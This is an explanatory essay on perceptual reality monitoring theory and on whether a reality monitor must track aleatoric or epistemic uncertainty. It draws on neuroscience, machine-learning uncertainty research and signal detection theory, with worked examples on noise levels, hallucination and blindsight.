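# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and which of them a reality monitor must track

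## What is a reality monitor, and what are the two kinds of uncertainty?

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether something in the mind reflects the outside world or comes from within, as imagination, memory and dreams do. In perception, the mechanism that does this is called a reality monitor. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau built a theory of consciousness around this mechanism, perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), and has worked on the theory with the philosopher Matthias Michel. On their view, a perceptual state, such as seeing a red dot, is conscious when the reality monitor marks it as a reliable reflection of the world. The theory also interests people who ask whether AI systems could be conscious, because it describes a mechanism that an engineer could look for in a machine or try to build.

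Engineers already have ways to measure how far to trust a machine's perception, and they usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Whether a reality monitor has to track one, both or neither depends on what it has to detect.

### Why a perceptual system needs a monitor

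A nerve cell that responds to faces also fires when no face is there. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, gives several reasons. The simplest is spontaneous noise. While someone quietly reads a page, cells that normally signal a visual edge, a 400-hertz tone or a cold big toe may fire without that stimulus, and in face-selective cells this spontaneous firing can be as fast as the response to a real face. Memory has a similar effect. If a person keeps five objects in mind for ten seconds with nothing to look at, a researcher can still read the objects' identities and locations from activity in the person's visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can also activate its representation before it arrives. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, give much the same list and add imagination, dreaming and activity that outlasts its cause.

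All of these are first-order representations, which are states of a perceptual system that represent something in the outside world, whether or not it is there. Spontaneous firing is internal noise, meaning activity that neither a present stimulus nor deliberate imagining has caused. In contrast, the system produces a remembered or imagined face by a more or less orderly process and may have good use for it. But this difference hardly matters for forming beliefs about the room, because neither the noise nor the face is a reason to think that someone is standing there.

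Michel's case for a monitor follows from this. The signals in a visual area can be very similar when a person sees a face, remembers one, or has a burst of noise in that area, but only the person who sees the face should believe that a face is present. Something between perception and belief therefore has to treat similar signals differently. This conclusion is fairly safe for any system that is noisy or that uses its perceptual machinery for more than perceiving. It leaves open how elaborate the mechanism has to be, and the argument so far doesn't involve consciousness.

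### From signal to stubborn belief

In PRM, the monitor's work begins when sensory areas send it signals. Some signals are too weak or too brief to reach it, and others come from cells that have no direct connection to it, such as the retina's output cells. Michel calls the monitor the "discriminator", after the part of a generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks that train against each other) that learns to tell real data from the other network's imitations.

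The monitor then combines several cues to classify a signal as real or not. Michel thinks the most important may be the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far present activity rises above the average level of noise. Other cues are whether the signal changes with the person's intentions and how predictable it is. Intention would not be enough by itself, because much of genuine perception also changes when people move their eyes at will. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) describe the monitor's task in terms of two dimensions: the strength of the first-order representation and its likely source, outside or inside. They contrast this with Stephen Fleming's related higher-order state space theory, in which the monitor chiefly assesses strength. A measure of strength alone would sometimes get the source wrong, because an imagined scene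 can be vivid and a real one dim.

The monitor produces a higher-order representation, a state that represents another state of the same system. Michel's hypothesis is that this representation works like a pointer in computer programming, a symbol that holds the address of a stored item and not the item itself. If a computer stores today's date at address 100, any program that needs the date can look it up by following, or "dereferencing", a pointer to that address. Similarly, if activity at "address 101" in the visual system represents a red dot, then on this hypothesis the monitor produces a pointer to 101 without representing the dot again. It also produces a signal of whether the activity there shows the present state of the world or came from inside the system. A scientist who records from the monitor should therefore be able to tell whether the person consciously sees something, but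 not necessarily what it is.

The pointer goes to the system that forms beliefs. When that system follows a pointer with a favourable verdict, the person acquires a strong disposition to believe that a red dot is out there, and argument doesn't remove it. Butlin and colleagues illustrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. People who know about the illusion still see unequal lines. Michel calls such dispositions stubborn and thinks they explain why nobody can reason a headache away.

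According to PRM, a person consciously sees the red dot when the monitor issues a pointer to the red-dot state and passes it to the belief system. If a fault keeps the signal from reaching the monitor, the visual system still represents the dot, but the person is unaware of seeing it and feels no inclination to believe it is there. If the monitor instead marks internal noise as real, the person hallucinates, consciously experiencing something that is absent.

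Imagination is harder for the theory to explain, because people consciously picture things they know to be unreal. A verdict of "internally generated" therefore cannot simply switch consciousness off. Butlin and colleagues mention two possible explanations. The monitor may classify imagery differently, which would explain why imagery feels different. Or imagery may carry a little of the same pull toward belief, which would explain why people more readily report seeing a target when it matches what they are imagining. The first explanation requires a monitor with at least three verdicts (real, imagined, noise), while the second requires a verdict that comes in degrees.

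Michel, following Lau, also describes a robot with such a monitor. It has colour sensors that sometimes fire because of noise in its circuits, and a general system for forming beliefs. When the monitor marks a "red" signal as reflecting the world, the robot is strongly disposed to believe that something red is in front of it. It might report that it knows nothing red is there but still has the urge to believe otherwise. Michel suggests that this robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like, but grants that intuitions about it vary. PRM alone doesn't explain why red looks the way it does, so Michel pairs it with a separate theory about how well a system can tell qualities apart.

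### How good is the evidence?

Some of the evidence for PRM comes from studies of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The size of one of its folds, the paracingulate sulcus, correlates with how well people do on reality-monitoring tasks, and the fold's shape helps to distinguish patients with schizophrenia who hallucinate from those who do not. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex also differs between items in view and items in memory. Michel collects these findings, which make it plausible that the prefrontal cortex contains a reality monitor. However, they are mostly correlations, and activity in a region can differ between seeing and remembering even if that region is not what makes seeing conscious.

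Visual tricks give a more direct test, since a monitor that relies on cues should be possible to deceive. A contact lens with a tiny projector can hold an image still on the retina, so that it follows every eye movement. Objects in the world don't behave like that, and the image usually fades from awareness. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc vanishes while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. New and Scholl, two psychologists whose work Michel draws on, suggested that the disc vanishes because it behaves like a blind spot caused by eye damage, staying still while everything around it moves. Both effects fit a mechanism that discards signals with the wrong signature. But they also fit a filter inside the visual system that has no pointers and no connection to belief, so they support the claim that signals are sorted more than they support the rest of the theory.

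In a 2006 experiment, Lau and Passingham asked people to identify a shape that a second image, the mask, made hard to see, and to say each time whether they had seen the shape or guessed. They found two masking conditions in which people were equally accurate but differed in how often they reported seeing the shape. Butlin and colleagues explain that higher-order theorists use this result against global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many processes at once. Wider availability should improve performance, but here awareness changed while performance stayed the same. This is a real difficulty for global workspace theory if the reports are accurate. It is weaker evidence that consciousness depends on a judgement about reality, because other theories can also separate awareness from accuracy.

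### The indicators HOT-1, HOT-2 and HOT-3

Butlin and colleagues surveyed the main scientific theories of consciousness, without setting out to defend PRM. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for being conscious. They derived fourteen properties, called indicators, from these theories. The more indicators an AI system has, the more likely they think it is to be conscious. Four indicators, labelled HOT, come from higher-order theories, and three of these concern the monitor and its surroundings.

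HOT-1, in the 2023 wording, is "generative, top-down or noisy perception modules". This means that the perceptual parts of the system can become active for reasons other than a present stimulus. It is included because a monitor serves no purpose in a system whose perceptual states always come from the world.

HOT-2 is "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise", where "metacognitive" means directed at the system's own states. Butlin and colleagues describe this monitoring as the main necessary condition for consciousness according to PRM and closely related theories.

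HOT-3 requires the system to be an agent that acts on a general body of beliefs, any of which it can use to examine any other. It must also have "a strong disposition to update beliefs" in line with the monitor's output. This is the stubborn disposition described earlier, and Lau and Michel have argued that existing AI systems lack it. A network that sorts real images from fakes but doesn't pass the result to anything that forms beliefs would not satisfy them.

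Researchers have since begun testing these philosophical indicators in experiments. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests HOT-3 by examining the internal states of language models. It reports that the models can predict their own latent belief states and adjust their behaviour when there is internal conflict, but it does not confirm the underlying mechanism. The study covers the monitoring of beliefs, whereas HOT-2 concerns perception.

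"Noise" in HOT-2 could mean only random firing, or it could mean any activity that the present world did not cause. Butlin and colleagues introduce PRM as a theory about distinguishing meaningful activity from noise, but their list of what the monitor must discriminate includes expectation, imagination and memory as well as random firing. A detector that identified only random firing would meet HOT-2 on the narrower reading, but it would classify a vivid memory as something currently seen.

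### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin, which Baker also uses in the glossary entry *Aleatoric uncertainty*. Someone who has watched the coin land ten thousand times knows that the chance of heads is one half, but can't predict the next toss any better than someone who has never seen it land. An example of epistemic uncertainty is a person who knows horses and zebras and comes across an okapi. They can see the animal clearly but can't name it because they have never learned what an okapi is. Looking it up in a field guide would quickly resolve their uncertainty.

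"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (TU Delft, *Uncertainty Classification*). The distinction is nearly as old as the mathematics of chance. Ian Hacking traced the two meanings of probability in a 1975 history, and Fox and Ulkumen (2011), who cite it, find both in Blaise Pascal's work. Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the outcome can differ each time the game is played. Shortly afterwards, Pascal treated belief in God as a wager in which God either exists or does not, and the gambler doesn't know which.

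Engineers later adopted the distinction for practical reasons. A committee on earthquake hazards, whose method the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews, insisted on handling the two kinds separately and on showing the epistemic part in full to users of the results. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gave a definition that many people in machine learning still cite. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The classification therefore depends on the modeller's situation. A physicist with a high-speed camera, who can measure how fast the coin spins as it leaves the thumb, may reasonably reclassify some of the coin's uncertainty as epistemic. So it is safer to call uncertainty aleatoric only relative to given inputs and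 a given kind of model.

The terms were used in machine learning by 2012 but became popular through the work of Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the best-known statement of the distinction for perception. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise and motion noise, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data can remove. Aleatoric uncertainty can vary from input to input. For example, a network that estimates distance from a photograph should be confident about a richly textured street and very unsure about a blank wall. In the paper's images, aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high for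 things that were rare in the training images, including people.

Kendall and Gal also ran the experiment behind the common advice to use epistemic uncertainty for unfamiliar input. They trained a distance-estimating network on a quarter, a half and then all of one image collection. Its average epistemic variance on test images from the same collection fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while its aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. They then tested the fully trained network on indoor scenes from another collection. Epistemic variance rose to 4.87, and aleatoric variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. They concluded from results like these that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar input and that a safety-critical system needs epistemic uncertainty to detect situations it has never encountered.

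In their other experiment, a network that had learned to label road scenes pixel by pixel also had to label indoor scenes. Its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold on the unfamiliar scenes, as expected, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, count the claim about unfamiliar input among several misleading ones in this literature. More broadly, they object that researchers use two words for more than two distinct quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, may refer to the randomness of the process that produced the data, or to the uncertainty a particular model would still have after unlimited data. These can differ, because a model with mistaken assumptions can stay unsure about something that is not random.

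The definition of epistemic uncertainty also has a gap, because it doesn't specify which data would reduce the uncertainty. More data would help the traveller puzzled by the okapi, but more pictures of horses would not. Young (2026) proves this point with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, the label is a coin flip independent of the hidden bit. At input 1, the label equals the hidden bit. All the training data come from input 0, but the model must predict the label at input 1.

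Somebody who knew the hidden bit would predict that label perfectly, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the field's standard measure counts one full bit as epistemic. A billion more examples at input 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example at input 1 would remove it. Young concludes that "more data removes it" means little until someone specifies which data, and separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The ordinary definition of epistemic uncertainty still holds if "more data" includes new kinds of data. Needing new kinds of data is a serious limitation for a perceptual system that keeps sampling the same surroundings.

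It is not obvious which kind of uncertainty, if either, a reality monitor would have to track to catch a face cell firing in an empty room. HOT-2 requires a mechanism that distinguishes reliable representations from noise, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty, but in this case no sensor has delivered a noisy picture of a face. An engineer who wanted to detect perceptions that a system should not trust would probably follow Kendall and Gal and use epistemic uncertainty, at least where the problem is unfamiliar input. But the system may know very well what faces look like.

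## Is the noise a reality monitor must catch the same as aleatoric uncertainty?

Researchers use "noise" for several different things. People call a face cell noisy when it fires in an empty room, and a photograph noisy when it is taken in bad light. A machine-learning measure that responds to one kind of noise may not respond to another, so a monitor for noise does not necessarily have to track aleatoric uncertainty.

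### Four things called noise

The noise that matters most in PRM arises inside the perceiver, as when the face cell fires although the eye has delivered a good picture of an empty room. Sensor noise enters earlier. A camera in dim light adds random speckle to its pictures, so all later processing starts from a bad picture.

A scene can be ambiguous without any randomness. Walker, Pohl and colleagues use the Necker cube as an example in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*. The lines in this drawing of a transparent cube are sharp and steady, but they fit two different three-dimensional cubes equally well. Looking at the drawing for longer doesn't settle which one it shows.

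Disagreement among the people who label training data is another kind of noise. In ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, several people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. They all read the same clear text but gave different answers. If 60 people out of 100 say yes, a researcher may record the correct answer as "yes, with probability 0.6". *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such figures come from a limited number of answers and can depend on how the researchers collected them. So some of this noise comes from the labellers and their instructions.

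An image classifier learns how probable each label is, given the image. In machine learning, aleatoric uncertainty usually means the uncertainty that would remain if the classifier got those probabilities exactly right. With clean images, it comes from ambiguity and disagreement among labellers. Sensor noise also counts, as in Kendall and Gal's definition, because a noisy image fits more labels than a clean one. Internal noise does not contribute, because an ordinary trained network produces the same activations every time it processes the same image.

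Aleatoric uncertainty can therefore be high when what is perceived is real, and low when it is not. If a walker sees a shape in fog that could be a cow or a boulder, the aleatoric uncertainty about the label is high, but there is a real object there, so a reality monitor should mark the shape as real. In the empty-room example, the picture leaves no doubt that the room is empty, so the aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero, but the monitor should reject the face cell's activity. A monitor that relied only on aleatoric uncertainty would reject the real shape in the fog and mistake the phantom face for a real one.

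Some neuroscientists nevertheless call internal noise aleatoric. Walker and colleagues list it under "aleatoric variability", next to random noise in the pixels of an image. They have a good reason, because the rest of the brain receives only the sensory cells' response to the image and has to infer what is in the world from that response.

Suppose a face is present 10% of the time, and a face cell fires strongly in 80% of the moments with a face and 10% of the moments without one. Strong firing with a face then happens 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8), and strong firing without one happens 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). When the cell fires strongly, the chance that a face is present is therefore 8/17, or about 47%. Someone looking at the image would have no doubt, but a monitor that has only the cell's response is almost maximally uncertain. More training could make the monitor's estimate of this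 47% very precise, but it wouldn't move the figure toward zero or one. In this sense, internal noise is aleatoric for the monitor, though not for a network that starts from the image.

### Aleatoric relative to what?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen say the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller's situation, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise describes it as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". Walker and colleagues similarly describe uncertainty in perception as a property of the relation between an observer and the world, not of the world alone.

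ProbabilityBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, has an unusually clear example. One of its simulated tasks is to predict from a short memo whether a committee will accept a research paper. Each paper has a level of 0, 1 or 2 for each of eight qualities, such as novelty, technical validity and clarity. A fixed rule computes a weighted sum of the levels, adds a small bonus for certain combinations, and then adds a hidden whole number that represents differences between committees. The committee accepts the paper if the total reaches 11.5 and the paper has no serious flaw in its validity. The eight levels and the hidden number therefore fully determine the outcome.

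One sample memo describes a theoretical paper that is sound, clear and well supported but not very novel or important. The rule gives it 12.0 points before the hidden number is added. That number is zero or more 86% of the time, and any negative value would get the paper rejected, so the probability of acceptance given the memo is exactly 0.86.

Now suppose there is no hidden number and the same paper is badly written. With its low novelty, it scores 9.8, and the committee rejects it. With middling novelty it would score exactly 11.5 and get in, and with high novelty it would score 13.2 and also get in. In this simulated world, 48% of papers have low novelty, 27% middling and 25% high. If the memo leaves out the novelty level, the best possible forecast is a 52% chance of acceptance, even though the outcome is already settled.

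Dai and colleagues calculated how often the best possible forecaster would be wrong across all the simulated papers. Without the hidden number, the error rate is zero if the memo gives all eight qualities, 7.5% if it omits novelty, and 9.2% if it omits validity as well. Studying more memos of the same kind would not lower these rates. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric for a reader who gets only the memo, but epistemic for one who can call the committee and ask about novelty.

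Not everyone accepts such a relative definition. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) defines aleatory uncertainty (the engineers' spelling) as what remains even under perfect knowledge. By that standard, neither ProbabilityBench nor the roll of a die contains any. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees that a die is random only for a model that leaves out the microscopic details, but argues that some randomness in fundamental physics belongs to the theory itself and that no richer model would remove it. "Aleatoric" can therefore mean either uncertainty that a given model cannot reduce or uncertainty that would remain under any model.

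The absolute definition may well be right for physics, but it gives odd results for a brain. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) names several causes of internal noise, including the random release of chemical signals at synapses and chaotic activity in networks of cells that excite and inhibit each other. Chaos is deterministic, so somebody who knew the exact state of every cell could in principle predict each spike. On the absolute definition, chaotic noise is therefore epistemic. But no monitor in a brain could have that knowledge, so the relative definition is the useful one for working out what a monitor has to track, and it has to be relative to the signals that reach the monitor.

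### Can a brain average its noise away?

A system that can look at a scene more than once can reduce the noise relative to the signal. If it adds up n independent responses to the same scene, the signal grows in proportion to n, while the typical size of the noise grows only in proportion to √n. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √n, so it is ten times higher with a hundred responses than with one.

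This reduction comes from new observations of the present scene. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as what more training data cannot reduce, with the input held fixed. So internal noise can be irreducible given one momentary response and still largely disappear within a second or two of looking, without the system learning anything general. It resembles the missing novelty rating, which one telephone call would supply but more memos of the same kind would not. Michel speculates that the brain could also use the monitor to decide when a signal is reliable enough to stop collecting evidence.

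Averaging also works across cells at a single moment. Beck and colleagues simulated a network of randomly firing cells that estimated an object's position from sight and sound. As they added cells, the error due to random firing shrank to almost nothing, because each cell's noise was independent of the others' and the errors cancelled.

This is awkward for the simplest argument for a reality monitor. If independent noise cancels across a large population, a stray burst in one face cell shouldn't lead anybody to believe in a face, and there is little left for a monitor to catch. The argument needs noise that many cells share. If part of each cell's noise is its own and part is common to all of them, the variance of the average over n cells is

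shared variance + (private variance ÷ n),

and adding cells never reduces the shared part.

Brains do have noise of this kind. The excitability of a sensory area, meaning how readily its cells fire, drifts up and down. Michel cites several experiments in which people were more likely to report a stimulus that wasn't there when excitability was high just before the trial. When they had to tell stimuli apart, they also rated visibility and confidence higher but were no more accurate. Michel suggests that the monitor works as if excitability were roughly constant, and so mistakes a general rise for a signal. On this account, waiting would help only if the person waited long enough for the drift to reverse.

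Averaging doesn't help a reality monitor catch memories and imagined images, and it can make them harder to catch. If someone holds a face in mind for ten seconds, the face is in every sample, so averaging the samples makes it look more like a steady object in the world.

### Approximate inference as a source of error

People's responses to an unchanging stimulus vary from trial to trial. Beck and colleagues used their network to argue that in complex tasks this variation comes mainly from suboptimal inference, rather than from random neural firing, as most models assume. Perception has to work back from sensory signals to their causes, and they call this inference suboptimal because the brain can only approximate the correct calculation.

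They explain the idea with a politician who pays two polling companies to measure an approval rating that never changes from 60%. One company asks 900 people each week and the other asks 100. The best estimate weights the companies 0.9 and 0.1, but a politician who wrongly assumes the samples are equal in size takes a plain average. The week-to-week standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and about 2.6 for the plain average. Both use the same polls, and the politician's arithmetic adds no randomness, so the extra variation comes entirely from the wrong weights.

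In a second demonstration, two simulated detectors judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right in an image with a little random pixel noise. One detector used the best possible filter for that patch, while the other used a filter built for stripes half as wide. The mismatched detector's output varied 54 times as much, and Beck and colleagues attribute more than 98% of its variability to the wrong filter. But they acknowledge that neither detector's output would have varied without pixel noise, so one could equally attribute all of the variability to the noise, which the wrong filter amplified.

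Their example of handwritten digits avoids this difficulty. A program that uses a simplified description of how a "2" changes as it rotates will classify some tilted 2s as 3s, even with perfect images and no random firing. In the network for sight and sound, giving too much weight to the less reliable sense also caused an error that adding cells could not remove. Beck and colleagues think that such shortcuts are unavoidable. A mammal can recognise tens of thousands of odours with about a thousand types of receptor. Odours combine by a simple rule, but working backwards exactly from receptors to odours takes time that grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter.

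They claim only that the brain's noise has little effect on behaviour in complex tasks. The best evidence against this claim comes from Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. They showed people 2 to 16 striped patterns in quick succession and asked which of two or three decks of patterns they came from. The decks overlapped, so people had to combine the evidence from all the patterns.

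People did worse than an ideal observer, and their excess variability grew with the number of cards. Noise in choosing the final answer can't explain this growth, because it would have added the same amount however many cards there were. Sensory noise was too small to explain the errors. That would have required a threshold of about 20 degrees for telling orientations apart, but the threshold measured on single cards was 2.4 degrees. In the two experiments that allowed a full breakdown, the researchers attributed 89% and 96% of the excess variability to combining the evidence. So far this supports Beck and colleagues, who also located the problem in inference rather than in the senses.

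A third experiment secretly showed participants each sequence of cards more than once. Somebody who follows a wrong but fixed rule should give the same answer each time, so different answers to the same sequence suggest that their reasoning fluctuates at random. Fixed biases, such as giving too much weight to the latest cards, accounted for only 33% of the suboptimality with two decks and 37% with three, and the remainder, about two-thirds, was random. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) had earlier also traced most of the variability in people's responses to noisy estimates of background probabilities and to a noisy decision process.

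These results are strong evidence against the view that people are mostly wrong in a consistent way, at least in tasks like these. They are weaker evidence against the "amplifier" version of the argument, because a wrong filter that magnifies fresh noise also gives a different answer on each repetition. The card task is also simpler than recognising a face in a crowd, the kind of task where Beck and colleagues expect approximation to matter most. Still, much of the error seems to arise while the brain interprets evidence, and a good part of that error seems to be random.

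A monitor could have trouble with such errors. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a group of striped patches. People adjusted almost perfectly when the patches were faint, which adds noise to seeing them. But when the patches were clear and tilted in many different directions, which adds noise to combining them, people were overconfident and failed to opt out of difficult trials. A model that did not account for the noise from combining reproduced this pattern. People seem to have a usable estimate of the noise in their early vision but a poor one of the noise they add when combining what they see.

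### Sorting the monitor's cases

Brief random firing is aleatoric for a monitor that has to judge a single momentary response. It is the part of PRM's "noise" that best fits the term "aleatoric", but also the part that averaging removes most easily.

Uncertainty about how noisy the system currently is, by contrast, is epistemic. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but engineers estimate how strong they tend to be from past records, and more records improve the estimate. Similarly, a monitor with better information about current excitability would make fewer mistakes, even if it could never predict the next spike. The false reports under high excitability look like a failure to keep the monitor's estimate of excitability up to date.

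Only some errors from approximate inference are epistemic. The politician's is, because the politician doesn't know the sample sizes but could look them up. The nose may have all the facts it needs but too little time to do the calculation, which is neither randomness nor missing knowledge. PRM would not normally count errors from approximate inference as noise. If somebody mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, the signal did come from outside, so a monitor that checks only the source would be right to pass it, although the resulting belief is false.

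Memory, imagination and expectation fit the description of aleatoric uncertainty worst. A person can remember a friend's face clearly, without noise or doubt about whose face it is, and the monitor must still determine where the activity came from. This can be described as uncertainty about a hidden fact, like the missing novelty rating, in which case whether it is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the brain's wiring. The source may be obvious if the monitor receives a copy of the command to imagine a face, but otherwise the monitor may have to infer it from indirect cues.

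But an image classifier measures uncertainty about the label, not the source. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses a separate term, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether a model contains the right variables. A system whose only variable is the object's identity lacks the variable a reality monitor needs, which is the source. It could label a face with zero aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even though the room is empty.

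## What must a monitor estimate in order to tell signal from noise?

A reality monitor's task is simplest when a signal can come from only two sources, a stimulus in the world or internal noise. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions about noisy signals, and Michel describes the monitor partly in its terms. The theory shows which quantities the monitor needs and when they stop helping.

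### Stimulus or noise?

Let x be the activity of a group of face cells at one moment. x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 0 without a face and on 2 with a face. The standard deviation is s in both cases, so a larger s means noisier cells. Assume a face is present half the time.

The likelihood of a given x is proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2s²) with a face and to exp(−x²/2s²) without one. The ratio of these likelihoods gives the odds that a face is present:

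exp((2x − 2)/s²)

The odds are even at x = 1, halfway between the two averages. Higher activity favours a face, and how strongly depends on the noise.

| Noise level s | Probability of a face at x = 1.5 | Best guesses that are correct | Activity needed for 90% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 98% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 84% | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 69% | 5.39 |

The same activity in the same cells can therefore be almost conclusive evidence or almost worthless. Michel quotes the psychologist Roger Shepard, who noted in 1981 that the absolute level of neural activity is only a crude guide to the stimulus because it also depends on the state of the sensory system. An activity of 1.5 in a quiet area (s = 0.5) is better evidence of a signal than an activity of 3 in a noisy area (s = 2), where the probability that a signal is present is only 0.73. This supports Michel's choice of the signal-to-noise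 ratio as the monitor's main cue.

A monitor doesn't need to know s if faces are present half the time and it only has to make its best guess. It should answer "face" whenever x is above 1, however noisy the cells are, and the noise affects only how often that guess is right. The monitor does need to know s if it must be 90% certain before answering "face", because that requires odds of nine to one, which it reaches at x = 1 + 1.1s². The same threshold applies if even odds are enough but faces are present only 10% of the time. Since most things that a cell could signal are absent at most moments, a real monitor would usually have to take the noise level into account.

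The monitor also needs a separate rule for turning a probability into a verdict. Peters critically examines a winner-take-all rule in *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, under which the monitor tags only one first-order representation as real. If all the candidates were equally noisy, this monitor could pick the strongest without estimating s, but it would pick the wrong one given the quiet and noisy areas described above.

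### The wrong noise level

Michel doubts that a monitor could track the exact distribution of noise across the whole perceptual system. More plausibly, it relies on assumptions, which can be wrong, about how noise changes over time and differs between groups of cells.

Suppose a monitor uses s = 0.5 when the true value is 2, and accepts a signal when it calculates at least a 90% chance of a face. Its threshold is then 1.27. If s were 0.5, it would accept 0.5% of noise and 93% of faces, and less than 1% of the signals it accepted would be noise. With s at 2, it accepts 26% of noise and 64% of faces, and 29% of the signals it accepts are noise.

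A mistake of this kind could explain why people more often report stimuli that are absent when their sensory cells are unusually excitable. It could also explain another result that Michel cites. In 2012, Rahnev and colleagues added noise directly to people's visual cortex, which made them less accurate at telling stimuli apart but more confident. The same arithmetic produces this pattern. If the noise rises from s = 1 to s = 2 and the monitor still assumes 1, the share of correct guesses falls from 84% to 69%, but the share of cases in which the monitor is at least 90% certain of its guess rises from 48% to 63%. Extra noise makes extreme activity more common, and the monitor treats extreme activity as strong evidence.

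Overestimating the noise has the opposite effect. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can answer some questions about what is there. Michel, following Lau, suggests that the damage weakens both noise and signals while the monitor's noise estimate stays at the old, higher level. In the model, a monitor with an estimate of s = 2 when the true value is 0.5 sets its threshold at an activity of 5.39. Real faces produce an average activity of 2 and almost never come near that threshold. If forced to guess, the system could still be right 98% of the time by using a threshold halfway between the averages for noise and faces.

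This neat explanation takes the patients' reports at face value. In their review of Lau's book *In Consciousness We Trust*, which has the same title, Phillips and Brown point out that a cautious person with weak awareness may also say "I saw nothing". The calculation shows that a wrong noise level would be enough for patients to guess well without the monitor's approval, but it can't show that blindsight patients lack experience.

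Michel's last example is the edge of the visual field, where people make more false alarms and are overconfident. The monitor may underestimate how noisy vision is there, or it may use the wrong shape for the noise distribution. The second error would matter even if the monitor estimated s perfectly, because two distributions can have the same standard deviation while one produces extreme values much more often.

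### Doubt about the noise level

The brain has to learn over time how its internal signals behave statistically, and this learning can go wrong, according to *The Higher-Order Bayesian Decision Theory of Consciousness* (2007), a lecture abstract on the website of CNRS, the French research organisation. Lau published a chapter with almost the same title a year later. If the monitor has to learn the noise level, its estimate may be uncertain as well as wrong.

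If a monitor initially considers s = 0.5 and s = 2 equally likely, it should put the probability of a face at 0.81 when x = 1.5. This is slightly higher than 0.77, the average of the probabilities for the two noise levels (0.98 and 0.56), because the activity is also evidence about the noise. An activity of 1.5 is somewhat more typical of the quiet system (s = 0.5), so the monitor should now give that system a 59% chance.

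A monitor that was certain of s = 0.83 would also reach 0.81, but the two monitors differ once the signal gets stronger. At x = 3, the certain one reaches 0.997. The unsure one reaches 0.89 at x = 2 but drops back to 0.81 at x = 3, because an activity of 3 would be surprising in a quiet system and suggests that the system is noisy. This drop depends on faces having a fixed average strength, which real faces don't, but it shows that a single intermediate estimate of the noise can't always replace uncertainty about it.

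This uncertainty about s is epistemic, like uncertainty about excitability, and in this example it is quite easy to reduce. Five readings that the monitor could identify as pure noise would typically shift the odds between the two noise levels from even to about a hundred to one or better. The aleatoric uncertainty would remain. With s = 2, a monitor that judges single readings will be wrong 31% of the time even if it uses each one optimally.

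When a signal can come only from a stimulus or from noise, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matter. The noise level determines how strongly the signal supports the presence of a stimulus, and uncertainty about that level also affects the monitor's judgment.

### A third source

If vividly imagining a face produces activity with the same distribution as seeing one, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of s, then any activity level x is as likely for a seen face as for an imagined one, whatever the value of s. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the activity doesn't help the monitor distinguish seeing from imagining.

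If faces, images and noise are equally common, an activity of 1.5 now gives a probability of 0.50 that a face is present when s = 0.5, 0.42 when s = 1 and 0.36 when s = 2. The probability can't exceed one half. Learning the exact noise level helps the monitor rule out noise, but doesn't help it tell perception from imagination.

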